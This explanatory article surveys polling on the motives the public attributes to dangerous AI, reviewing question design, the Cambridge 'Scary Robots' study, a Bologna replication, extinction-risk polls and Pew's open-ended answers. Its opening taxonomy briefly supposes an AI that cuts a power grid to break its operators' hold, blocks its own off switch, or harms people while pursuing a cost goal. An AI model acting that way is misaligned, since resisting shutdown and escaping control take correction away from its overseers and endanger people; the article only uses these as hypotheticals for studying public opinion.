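# What surveys show about the motives the public attributes to dangerous AI

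## What would a survey have to ask to learn which motive people give a dangerous AI?

Pollsters have asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2014, mostly about how people feel about the technology, how much they use it and how firmly they want governments to control it. The Pew Research Center asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In 2026, 52% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited (Knight, 2026, *Pew survey*).

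Some of this concern is about jobs or privacy, and some is about AI as a danger to life, even to humanity's survival. Pollsters seldom ask people with the second concern what would drive the AI, or the people behind it, to do such harm. The answer could matter for policy, because someone who imagines an AI that hates people may want different laws from someone who imagines a terrorist using AI. Only a survey that asks about both motive and policy can show whether people's views divide this way.

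### Five pictures of one disaster

Suppose a country's power grid goes down, an AI system is involved, and people die. At least five different stories fit those facts.

| Picture | What it means | How the grid goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | An AI wants to hurt people | The AI cuts the power because it wants people to suffer |
| Rebellion | An AI turns on its makers because it resents or rejects being controlled | The AI cuts the power to break its operators' hold over it |
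| Accident | An AI malfunctions or errs, with no aim behind the harm | The AI misreads a sensor and disconnects healthy lines |
| Indifference | An AI competently pursues some goal and gives no weight to the people in its way | The AI, told to reduce running costs, finds that an idle grid is the cheapest grid |
| Misuse | People do harm on purpose, with AI as their tool | Hackers direct an AI to break into the control rooms |

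Accident and indifference are easy to confuse because nobody intends harm in either case. The difference is whether the AI malfunctioned. The AI with the misread sensor failed at its task, while the cost-cutting AI did exactly what its goal required. Rebellion can also look like indifference. An AI might block its own off switch because it resents the people who control it, or because it can't finish its work if it is turned off. A survey question that describes only the blocked switch doesn't distinguish between these motives.

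Polls often merge two questions that run through the table. The first is who or what starts the harm (its source), and the second is what moves that person or machine (the motive). In misuse, a human starts the harm, and the motive is a human one such as greed, hatred or war. In an accident, a fault starts it and there is no motive. Malice, rebellion and indifference all begin with the AI acting on its own initiative, so they can be grouped as "autonomous harm". A respondent who says the danger comes from "the AI itself" has therefore identified the source, but the pollster still doesn't know whether this person pictures a machine that hates, revolts or does not care.

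### Why a measure of fear is no measure of motive

About two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a *Politico* poll published in September 2026 and reported in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026). A believer in any of the five pictures could have given that answer. One respondent might expect a cult to use AI to design a virus (misuse), another might expect a faulty warning system to start a nuclear war (accident), and a third might expect a very capable machine to turn farmland into data centres (indifference). Others might expect hatred or revolt. Frightened people may lean towards one of these pictures, but the question about fear can't show that on its own.

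The yearly survey of Americans' fears by Chapman University in California, which made news in October 2026, has the same gap. According to *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025), the university's page for the previous edition, a representative national sample answers questions on more than 90 fears, and the researchers rank each fear by the share of people who are "afraid" or "very afraid" of it. In 2026 two fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) lists AI "harming the political process" third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, with corrupt government officials first and another world war second. Fears that AI would harm the environment, replace human workers and damage personal relationships ranked lower, all within the top 25 or close to it.

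Each of these items mentions AI and the thing it would damage, but not a reason. A person who fears for the political process may be thinking of a campaign that floods the country with fake videos, a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date, a recommendation system that maximizes attention and angers people as a side effect, or a machine that schemes for power. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) even had an item on the blackout itself, and 47.1% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of a "Collapse of the Electrical Grid". The item specified no cause, so it would cover a collapse caused by a storm, a foreign army or an AI.

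The ranking is hard to interpret even as a measure of fear. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports figures of 51.9% for AI harming the political process and 51.8% for a loved one falling gravely ill. Among some 1,200 respondents, that difference is about one person, yet Tangermann's headline has Americans more scared of AI than of a loved one getting cancer. The Popular Science article also wrongly calls 2026 the first year in which Chapman asked about AI. The 2025 list had an item on AI replacing people in the workforce, but its 49.2% was too low for the top ten. In 2026 the economy item reached seventh place with 49.7%. A rank depends on how afraid people are of everything else on the list, and several other fears had receded since 2025.

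### What surveys of AI usually ask

Chapman's omission is typical of the field. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sort the questions that pollsters ask into six themes:

- awareness, knowledge and use of AI
- general attitudes towards it
- its risks, benefits and impacts
- its development, regulation and governance
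- particular applications, such as AI in medicine
- differences between individuals and groups

A question about the motives of a dangerous AI could fit under the theme of risks or the theme of beliefs about what AI can do, but it is not a theme of its own. Under the second theme, pollsters already ask how intelligent robots are and when machines might become sentient.

The overview also draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023. In the 189 public-opinion studies among its sources, 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe, 7% about what they do and only 4% about what they feel. A view about what would motivate an AI is a belief, so motive questions are scarce because pollsters have asked about other beliefs, not because they are reluctant to ask about beliefs at all. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the field largely lacks established,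 tested ways to measure the same attitude across studies, so a newcomer who wanted to ask about motives would find few ready-made tools. In many surveys, researchers also assume that respondents already know what AI is.

### Question formats and how each can mislead

People answer an open question in their own words, while a closed question gives them answers to choose from or a statement to rate. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment that shows how much this difference matters. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to their decision. The economy was chosen by 58% of respondents when interviewers offered five issues, but named by only 35% when they offered none. Of the people who answered freely, 43% named something that was not among the five, compared with 8% of those who had heard the list.

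Likewise, if a survey about AI lists "an AI that hates humanity" but not indifference, some people will choose hatred who had never thought of it, and nobody will choose indifference, although some may have had it in mind. The order of the options also matters. People who fill in a questionnaire themselves tend to pick answers near the top, while people on the telephone favour the ones they heard last, which is why Pew shuffles the order. Pew's guide also advises four options, or perhaps five at most. The five pictures would reach that limit, leaving no room for "something else" or "not sure".

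Leaving out those last two options could make people's views look firmer than they are. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the opposite, and 43%, the largest group, said the risks and benefits were equal. Had the survey not offered that answer, many of the 43% would presumably have picked a side, and the results would have suggested a conviction they didn't hold.

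Open questions let people describe a motive in their own words instead of choosing from a list. But Pew Research Center notes that more people skip them than skip closed questions, both online and by phone. The answers are often only a few words long, and one like "It will take over" fits malice, rebellion and indifference equally well. Somebody then has to sort thousands of these answers into categories, and a sorter who grew up on films about robot revolts may see rebellion where the respondent meant something vaguer. Respondents are also much more likely to repeat ideas from earlier closed questions on the subject, so an open question about motive belongs near the start of a questionnaire.

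Among closed questions, a single agree-or-disagree statement is the easiest to write and among the least reliable. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they get, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. According to Pew's guide, this bias is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and stronger again when an interviewer is present. A pollster could find majorities in the same sample for "AI will turn against its makers" and for "the real danger of AI is the people who misuse it", and would not know which people find more likely. In a 2019 study, Cambridge researchers instead asked people to rate their concern about a statement that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us (the uprising item). This avoids the word "agree" but still asks about only one idea at a time.

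Pew instead recommends forced choice, in which respondents must pick between rival statements. Quinnipiac University's pollsters used this format with users, malfunctions and the AI itself as the options, so their question was about the source of the danger. Forced choice stops respondents from simply agreeing with everything, but those who hold two views must drop one, and those who hold none must make one up. The statements must also differ in only one respect. If one option is "an AI that hates us kills everyone" and the other is "a faulty AI causes accidents", respondents are choosing between death tolls as well as motives, and researchers cannot tell which difference decided the answer.

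Experiments can test whether the motive people read about affects their other answers. The researcher splits the sample at random, gives each group a different description, and then asks everyone the same question. Random assignment should make the groups alike in every other way, so a difference in their answers that is too large for chance must come from the descriptions. A few added words can produce such a difference. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew that they favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned possible thousands of American casualties. A researcher can likewise have one group read about a hateful AI and another about a malfunctioning one, and then ask both about regulation. This measures how a description affects people's answers, but not which motive they had in mind beforehand. Readers may also think a hateful AI is cleverer and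 stronger than a broken one, so a difference in their answers could be due to the AI's perceived power rather than its motive.

### Samples and margins of error

The survey would also need a representative sample, meaning one that resembles the population it stands for. The surest way to get one is probability sampling, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. This method is expensive, and only 18% of the 112 studies in the database behind the Centre's overview used it. Another 39% recruited people online and set quotas or made adjustments, while 43% recruited online and did neither.

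Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting the answers. If women are half of the population but only 40% of the sample, the pollster counts each woman's answer 1.25 times and each man's about 0.83 times. This corrects only the imbalances that the pollster knows about. If a sample had the right number of women but far too many science-fiction readers, the pollster wouldn't notice, and that could seriously distort the results of a survey about AI's motives.

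Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by luck. The margin of error expresses how much. For a simple random sample it is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n the number of people. With 1,000 people and an answer at 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or 0.031: about 3 percentage points either way. In 95 of 100 such samples the true share would lie within that distance of the result. Chapman's 2026 survey had over 1,200 respondents, for whom the formula gives 2.8 points, yet Popular Science reports a margin of 3.79 and concludes that places three to ten are a toss-up. The larger figure most likely reflects weighting, which makes a sample about as precise as a smaller one, here of some 670 people. No margin of error covers a badly worded question. That error would be the same with a million respondents.

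### A questionnaire that could tell the pictures apart

A survey would have to ask its questions in a particular order. It would start with an open question, before any mention of robots or takeovers: "Suppose an AI were involved in a disaster that killed many people. What do you think would have happened?" It would then ask respondents to choose who or what would start the harm, with the options in random order and "not sure" among them. Only people who answered that the AI itself would start the harm would be asked about its motive. They would choose between an AI that wants to hurt people, one that rejects human control, and one that pursues some other goal without taking people into account. Every option would describe a disaster of the same size. A separate question would ask how likely such a disaster is, so that researchers could compare fear with motive.

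If a third of 1,000 respondents blame the AI itself, only those 333 people are left for the question about motive, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to more than 5. A larger sample would reduce that error, but it would not show whether respondents mean their answers literally. Someone who ticks "it wants to hurt people" may be speaking figuratively, as people do when they say that a car does not want to start. To find out, the pollster would have to ask whether the respondent thinks an AI can want anything.

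## What did the Cambridge survey show about fear of an uprising?

*Scary Robots* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge and Kate Coughlan of the BBC, reports one of the few surveys to include a robot uprising among its items. In the survey, 45% of British respondents were concerned about this item, which the researchers called "uprising". Whether this means that nearly half of Britain feared a machine revolt depends on where the item came from and how the researchers worded it.

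### Four hopes and their dark sides

The item comes from a framework that Cave and Dihal published earlier the same year. They reviewed about 300 fiction and non-fiction works about intelligent machines and found that four hopes recurred in Western stories in English. Each hope had a matching fear, which was roughly what the hope turns into when people get too much of what they wanted or lose control of it.

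People want first of all to stay alive and healthy, and AI might help them through new drugs and personalised medicine. Cave and Dihal call this hope immortality. The matching fear is inhumanity, because a person who keeps extending life by technical means may end up more machine than human. People also hope that machines will do the tedious work (ease), but then nobody may need the people any more (obsolescence). AI might fill their free time with entertainment and company (gratification), until they prefer it to each other (alienation). Finally, anyone who has all this will want to protect it. AI could give them better weapons and so power over others (dominance), but the fear is that the AI will turn on the people who built it (uprising).

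The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) traces the long history of that last fear in fiction. The report grew out of four workshops for more than 150 experts, held by the Cambridge centre and the society, which is Britain's academy of sciences. The earliest intelligent machines in Western literature are loyal. In Homer's *Iliad*, golden attendants serve the god who made them, and in other Greek legends the bronze giant Talos guards Crete by throwing stones at pirates. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) set the pattern for stories in which creations rise against their creators, although her creature is biological. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", the robots rebel against their masters and destroy them. The *Terminator* films and the television series *Westworld* also show machines rebelling against humans.

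*R.U.R.* is about rebellion in the strict sense, because its robots reject their masters. But the framework sorts stories by what people hope to gain and fear to lose, not by motive, and in an uprising people lose control over their own power. Control was also a central theme of the workshops. An analysis presented there, of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, found that control or its loss came up repeatedly in films about AI. Loss of control fits several of the five pictures, though, so "uprising" was already a broad category before it became a survey question.

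### How the survey worked

The market research company GfK ran the survey online for the BBC. It invited everyone on a panel of more than 20,000 people selected to resemble the British population, and 1,078 completed the questionnaire. The researchers then weighted the answers.

Respondents first answered two questions about devices and technology in general, then said whether they had heard of AI and described it in their own words. Next they read a short definition of AI as computer systems that do things that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating. They then saw eight statements in random order. The table gives the uprising item in full and shortens the other seven.

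| Hope and fear | Statement for the hope | Statement for the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality and inhumanity | AI might transform medicine so that we could live forever | AI might enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human |
| Ease and obsolescence | AI might make daily life easier by doing more tasks | We might rely too much on machines, which could replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising |
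| Gratification and alienation | AI might become the perfect friend | AI might meet our desires so well that we prefer it to people |
| Dominance and uprising | AI might strengthen our military with smarter weapons | "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us" |

Respondents said which of these ideas they had come across in the media or in conversation. They rated their feelings about each on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited. A second 10-point scale measured how likely people thought each statement was to come true, with 8 to 10 counting as likely. Somebody who gave a 4 on the first scale was leaning towards worry but doesn't appear among the concerned. The results for the four fears were:

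| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% |

### Was uprising a leading fear?

Uprising came third of the four fears by the share of people concerned, six points behind obsolescence and alienation. That gap is bigger than chance would usually produce if this were a random sample of 1,078 people. On the other two measures, uprising came second to obsolescence. It was well known, fairly worrying and, to many people, fairly plausible, whereas alienation worried more people but few thought it likely. Uprising can fairly be called one of the leading fears in the survey, though obsolescence ranked above it on all three measures. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), an American study in which people volunteered their fears, found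 a similar pattern, with 330 participants mentioning fewer jobs 144 times and an uncontrollable AI 49 times.

Someone who wanted to put uprising at the top could cite the average scores. Uprising and obsolescence tied for the most worried average, at 3, while alienation had a 4. But obsolescence and alienation had identical shares of concerned people (51%) and of excited people (8%), so rounding to whole numbers may have turned a tiny difference into a full point. The averages also fit badly with the percentages. For the immortality statement, 25% of respondents were excited and 21% were concerned, which leaves 54% in between. Even if every excited person had chosen 10, every concerned person 3 and everyone else 7, the average would have been only

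0.25 × 10 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.54 × 7 = 6.91

Cave and colleagues report 7. For that to be an ordinary average, nearly everyone would have had to pick the highest number in their band, which is hard to believe. The column either contains something else or has a mistake in it, so the percentages are safer to rely on.

The researchers admit another weakness in the ranking. Through an oversight, the obsolescence statement covered relationships and socialising as well as jobs, although relationships were supposed to belong to alienation. People could therefore worry about that statement for several reasons, while the uprising statement contained only one idea. An obsolescence statement about jobs alone might have worried fewer people, and uprising might then have ranked higher.

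Asked how likely an uprising was to come true, 30% of respondents gave it a score of 8 or more, 16% gave it 3 or less, and the rest, a little over half, fell in between. Cave and colleagues write that most respondents thought it likely, a summary that needs care because so many scores were in the middle. Only 20% to 23% of each age group expected an uprising to affect them personally in their lifetime, compared with 33% to 40% for obsolescence.

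### What respondents actually rated

All of these figures are based on responses to the sentence "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It describes no revolt, hatred, intention or even harm, since the computers do nothing with their power. The researchers named the item "Uprising", and nothing in their account suggests that respondents saw that name.

As with the general polls on fear, people with any of the five pictures in mind could have been concerned about this statement. Greater power makes a hateful machine more dangerous, lets a resentful one throw off its operators and makes an indifferent one harder to stop. A fault does more damage in a powerful computer that runs banks and hospitals, and misuse fits if "us" means ordinary people and the powerful computers belong to a government or a company. Other respondents may have had no disaster in mind and disliked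 the idea of being less powerful than computers. Some may have taken "powerful" to mean fast at calculating, so they could have called the statement likely without predicting a disaster.

The 45% could therefore include many people who feared a revolt, or hardly any. It isn't an upper limit either, because a respondent who feared a revolt but thought the sentence was about processing speed may have given it a middling score. The survey did measure concern about a condition that stories of autonomous harm usually depend on, since an AI weaker than people could hate or ignore them without much effect. That is useful, but it doesn't distinguish between fears of malice, rebellion and indifference.

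The wording may also have affected the likelihood score. Cave and colleagues note that statements about extremes, such as living forever or having the perfect friend, scored lower than statements about gradual change, such as easier lives or a stronger military. "More powerful than us" is a mild description of a scenario called an uprising. A statement that computers might rise up and overthrow humanity could well have seemed likely to fewer people, and it might have worried them more.

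The dominance statement is the closest the survey came to misuse, since it described humans with AI weapons. More people thought it likely (42%) than thought the uprising statement likely (30%), but fewer were concerned about it (34%). The two statements differ in too many ways to conclude that people found human misuse more probable and machine power more frightening. The dominance statement was about "our" military and gave a reason to welcome the weapons, yet it still concerned twice as many people as it excited (17%). Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents may not have identified with their own country's armed forces, or may have objected to machines that choose and kill their own targets. The first reason is about the people in charge of the AI and the second is about what the AI does, so even here the result doesn't show who or what people were afraid of.

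The researchers wanted to know how familiar these stories were and how people felt about them. They didn't claim to have measured motives. They recommended interviews to find out which stories had given people their ideas about AI.

### Answers in people's own words

One question in the survey might have revealed what motives respondents attribute to AI. Before showing them the eight statements, the survey asked respondents "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence (AI) to a friend?", and 622 wrote an answer. The statements could not have influenced these answers, but the question didn't ask what respondents feared about AI, only how they would describe it.

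About 42% of the answers described computers doing things like thinking, learning or making decisions, which the researchers accepted as a plausible definition. A quarter (156 answers) mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues consider this less accurate, because many robots are not very intelligent and AI doesn't need a body. They worry that people who imagine AI with a body may think about killer robots with guns and overlook problems such as biased algorithms. But the word "robot" implies only a body, and could just as well refer to a robot butler or a machine on a car assembly line.

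Of the respondents, 7.7% expressed anxiety when they could have given a neutral description. One of them gave the answer "scary robots", which the paper uses in its title. Thirty-six answers were little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy", with no reason given for the fear. One of the longer answers was that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". That respondent seemed to imagine an AI in charge but didn't explain why it would take over. The answer could describe an AI that wants power or one to which people had gradually handed all their decisions.

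Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, a film about a robot boy who longs to be loved. Its title is also the term respondents had to explain. Two named *The Terminator*. The researchers rightly call these numbers too small to support a conclusion. The low count doesn't rule out that films have influence, because people can absorb a story without citing it.

Later in the survey, 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and the researchers asked them why. Many said that they were too old, that nobody would ask them, or that technology advances whatever anyone does. Those who said who was in control named companies, scientists and governments. One respondent, afraid and angry at the people who build AI, complained that "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". But the question was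 about human influence, which invited complaints about other people, so the answers don't show that respondents thought the machines were harmless.

### Who had heard the story, and who was asked

Men were more likely than women to have heard the idea in the uprising item (48.0% compared with 39.3%). People in the higher British social grades (ABC1), who have more education and higher incomes, were also more likely to have heard it than people in the lower grades (C2DE), by 47.1% to 38.7%. Age made no significant difference.

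Cave and colleagues suggest that men knew the story better because science fiction has aimed mostly at adolescent boys for much of its history. The result for social grade surprised them, because tabloid newspapers often illustrate even harmless news about AI with the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films, and they had expected tabloid readers to know the story well. One possible explanation is that these readers didn't connect the skeleton with the survey's sentence about powerful computers. These differences concern who had heard the idea. The researchers report no such breakdown for who was concerned about it, so the survey isn't evidence that men fear an uprising more than women do.

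It is also unclear whom the percentages describe. When asked whether they had ever heard of AI, 85% of respondents said yes, 11% said no and 4% didn't know. According to the description of the questionnaire, the last two groups got no further questions, but Cave and colleagues later write that all participants saw all eight statements. These accounts conflict unless "participants" means only those who continued. If the survey did end early for 15% of the sample, about 916 people rated the statements. The 45% who were concerned about the uprising item would then be about 38% of everyone who took part, and the 30% who thought it likely would be about 26%. The order of the four fears would stay the same.

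The researchers also could not break down every result by age or social grade, because some subgroups were too small. They warn against applying British answers to other countries, because attitudes to AI differ between cultures.

### An Italian version with different words

Sartori and Bocca (2022), two sociologists in Italy, later asked a different group about the same eight ideas in *Minding the gap(s)*. They emailed a questionnaire to the students and staff of the University of Bologna, and 5,391 people completed it. They don't claim that the sample represents Italy, and 77% of it was under 30. Two partners in the same project, Umeå University in Sweden and Italy's National Research Council, also ran surveys but had problems collecting answers, according to the project's summary page, AI4Europe's *What idea of AI?*.

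Sartori and Bocca changed the Cambridge wording. In their uprising statement, AI could give computers so much power and autonomy that they "no longer need human control". They also asked how likely each scenario was within the next 15 years, while the Cambridge question on likelihood had no time limit. The table compares their results with the British ones. Sartori and Bocca report results for women and men separately, so the Bologna figures here are averages weighted by the number of each.

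| Fear | Concerned, UK | Concerned, Bologna | Likely, UK | Likely, Bologna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation | 51% | 94% | 18% | 66% |
| Obsolescence | 51% | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| Uprising | 45% | 86% | 30% | 24% |
| Inhumanity | 38% | 82% | 12% | 47% |

Only the order of the concerns can be compared between the Bologna and British surveys, and it is nearly the same in both, with uprising third of the four. The Bologna figures don't mean that Italians were twice as worried, because the concerned and the excited add up to 100% in Sartori and Bocca's results, so they evidently had no middle group, while a large part of the British sample was in the middle.

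Uprising was the second most likely of the fears in Britain but the least likely in Bologna. The stronger wording in Bologna could explain this, since computers that need no human control are a bigger step than computers that are "more powerful". So could the 15-year limit, or the young and highly educated Bologna sample. Familiarity with computing probably mattered too. Of respondents with a computing degree, 19% thought uprising likely, against 27% of those with no such background. Sartori and Bocca write that three in ten respondents found the scenario plausible, but their figures of 29% for women and 18% for men make it about one in four overall.

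The new wording comes a little closer to autonomous harm, because it describes a machine that runs without people. But a machine that "no longer needs" human control can still accept it, as a driverless train does. A respondent could be concerned that such computers might revolt, make mistakes with nobody there to correct them, or put the people who used to control them out of work.

Sartori and Bocca found people who wrote about loss of control in their own words. One saw "a concrete chance that robots will escape human control". Two others were troubled by machines that act rationally, as humans do. Sartori and Bocca take such answers as a sign that people credit AI with human agency, but the questionnaire may have given these two the idea. It defined AI as systems that make decisions without explicit instruction and, to some extent, act rationally like a human, and both respondents repeated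 the part about acting rationally almost word for word.

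## What do people describe when no list is put before them?

To find out which dangers people think of without a questionnaire suggesting them, Elsey and Moss (2024) gave adults in Great Britain three empty boxes and asked for the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". Their study, *British public perception of existential risks*, was for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The survey ran online from 31 July to 2 August 2024, and 1,452 people remained after quality checks. A language model sorted the answers into 20 categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand and weighted the results to match the British population.

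Respondents named climate change most often (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and cosmic events such as asteroid impacts (25%). Nine percent named AI, about the same share as named natural disasters (10%).

Respondents had only three boxes for their answers, which affects who names AI. Supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to mention it, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto had raised no concerns about AI. One explanation they offer is that Reform voters named climate change less often, which left a box free for AI. If that is right, the result reflects these voters' views on climate change more than their views on AI.

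### A rising number of Americans name AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make the public more aware of threats to humanity's survival, has asked Americans much the same question since December 2022. It asks them to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, in order of probability. It counts everyone who mentions AI, robots or computers, but not those who say only "technology".

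| Date | Americans who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 (latest survey) | 34% |

The first figure comes from the study behind the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, which tested whether articles and videos about AI change people's minds. The study ran ten surveys of 50 people each, some American and some Dutch. Participants answered the question about extinction before they saw the article or video. Elsey and Moss report that about 11% of the Dutch participants named AI. The later surveys covered only Americans, so the latest Dutch figure is from 2022.

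The early rise from 6.9% to 12.3% was growth of 78%. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports it as growth of 178%, but that is the second figure as a percentage of the first.

The exact level of these figures is less certain than their rise. The latest survey had 300 participants, and for two random samples of that size, a change from 24% to 34% is larger than chance would usually produce. But the participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to join studies, and the Observatory says only that it selected adults who lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. A reader who commented on the first study warned that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and well educated. Elsey and Moss also recruited through Prolific, but they weighted their sample by education and vote, among other things. Some of the Observatory's participants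 didn't take the questions seriously, and the Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own.

It tentatively attributes the latest jump to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI. The survey can't test that explanation, because it had no question about where people got the idea. The trend is so steep that older figures are an unreliable guide to the present. The British 9% is from 2024, and the same question would probably produce a higher number today.

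### Why a list produced 44%

In April 2023, 12% of the Observatory's participants named AI unprompted. That same month, YouGov gave 1,000 adult US citizens a list of nine possible causes of the end of the human race and asked them to rate the likelihood of each separately. In that online survey, conducted from 7 to 11 April, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it.

The British 9% and this 44% are hard to compare because the surveys differed in country, in the list and in the limit of three answers. A few other surveys help to separate the effects of these differences.

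| Country and date | What respondents did | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, summer 2024 | Wrote down three causes | 9% |
| United States, April 2024 | Wrote down three causes | 15% |
| Britain, 2023 | Picked up to three causes from a list | 17% |
| United States, April 2023 | Rated nine causes one by one | 44% |

The first two rows suggest that the difference between countries accounts for about 6 of the 35 points, or fewer if the Observatory's unweighted sample was keener on AI than Americans in general. The first and third rows suggest that offering a list adds about 8 points within Britain. If these effects add up, about 20 points remain, and the most likely reason is that YouGov let Americans rate every cause instead of making them choose. These are rough estimates because the surveys also differ in date and sample.

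The three-choice limit matters so much because many people worry about more than three things. YouGov's American poll also asked, in a separate question, how concerned people were about each cause. 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, 66% about world war, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI. Fewer were concerned about an act of God, an asteroid, a worldwide inability to have children or an alien invasion. The nine percentages add up to 418, so the average respondent was concerned about more than four of the nine causes. AI ranked fifth, so someone who was worried about AI but ranked the causes in that order would not have picked it if limited to three.

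Offering a list probably has a larger effect than the 8 points suggest. According to Elsey and Moss, people in the British poll that offered a list seem to have ticked about two causes on average, while nearly everyone in their own survey wrote down three. AI therefore made up roughly 3% of the causes people wrote down and 8% or 9% of those they ticked. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, unless a list shows them that it is an acceptable answer.

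Some evidence also suggests that naming a cause creates concern. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending. YouGov attributes the pattern to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more convincing than a general one that includes it. Some of the 44% may therefore have formed their view of AI while filling in the questionnaire.

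Even without that effect, the two formats would measure different things, because people who write AI in one of three boxes are ranking it above other dangers, while people who rate it "somewhat likely" are judging AI alone. Someone can put AI in the third box and still think the chance is tiny, and Elsey and Moss note that their question didn't ask how likely each danger was. In an earlier Rethink Priorities poll, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was around 1%.

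Newer closed questions also give different figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled from 29 May to 3 June 2026 said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In the *Politico* poll published that September, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity. The Observatory's 34% lies between the two, so an open question no longer always gives the lower figure. Jain's 27% is lower than YouGov's 44%, but "likely" is a stricter test than "at least somewhat likely", and registered voters are a different group from adult citizens, so the drop isn't evidence that Americans have become less worried. Only 6% of the voters in the poll Jain reports named AI as one of their two top issues, so many of the people who expect extinction don't treat AI as a political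 priority.

### A cause of extinction is not a motive

All these surveys asked what might kill everyone, but not how or why. In the British survey, Elsey and Moss counted an answer as AI if it referred to "robots, AI, or artificial intelligence", and about 130 people gave such an answer. These answers fit all five pictures, as do scores in polls about fear.

The sorting may also hide some people who picture AI being misused or making a mistake. A respondent who expects terrorists to design a virus with the help of AI might write "man-made virus", which would be sorted under man-made pandemics. Another who expects an AI to launch nuclear missiles by mistake might write "nuclear war". Neither would be counted in the 9%. Nobody asked the people who wrote "AI" what they pictured, but they probably see the machine as the main actor, so this group may lean towards autonomous harm.

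### Pew asked people for their reasons

A Pew survey comes closer, because it asked people why they thought AI was dangerous. Pew questioned 5,023 American adults, most of them online, from 9 to 15 June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. In a random half of the sample, Pew asked the 1,515 people who had given such a rating to explain "the main reason" for it in their own words. Coders then sorted the replies and could give one reply several codes.

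Pew Research Center (2025) published the share for every code. The main ones were:

| Reason for rating the risks high | Share |
|---|---|
| Loss of human abilities and connections | 27% |
| – of which dependence on AI, thinking less or laziness | 22% |
| Less accurate information | 18% |
| – of which difficulty telling what is real | 11% |
| – of which misinformation | 6% |
| – of which mistakes by AI | 3% |
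| Human control of AI | 17% |
| – of which AI taking over | 9% |
| – of which no control over AI | 8% |
| People using AI for bad purposes, such as scams and hacking | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% |
| No answer | 16% |

The typical worry was that people would become lazy or stop thinking for themselves. More than twice as many gave that reason as wrote about AI taking over, which tied with job loss. Some people therefore describe the *Terminator* story in their own words, but it is not the dominant worry, at least when the question is about risks to society as a whole. In the American study in which participants volunteered their fears, by contrast, they mentioned fewer jobs about three times as often as an uncontrollable AI. Pew asked for one main reason, whereas the American study collected fears, so a common but secondary worry such as jobs was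 more likely to appear in the American study.

The people who wrote about AI taking over represent only about 5% of American adults, since they were 9% of the 57% who rated the risks high. Adding those who wrote about a lack of control brings the share to about 10%. Both are low estimates of how many people hold such fears. Pew asked for reasons only from people who rated the risks high, though people who rated them medium may fear a takeover too, and 16% of those asked left the box empty.

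Pew put a similar question to the other half of the sample, asking people who rated the benefits of AI as low to explain that rating. Only 4% of these 421 people wrote about AI taking over, while 27% wrote about dependence, thinking less or laziness. This is a different group of people, but the question probably matters as well, because takeover is a more obvious reason to call a technology dangerous than to rate its benefits as low.

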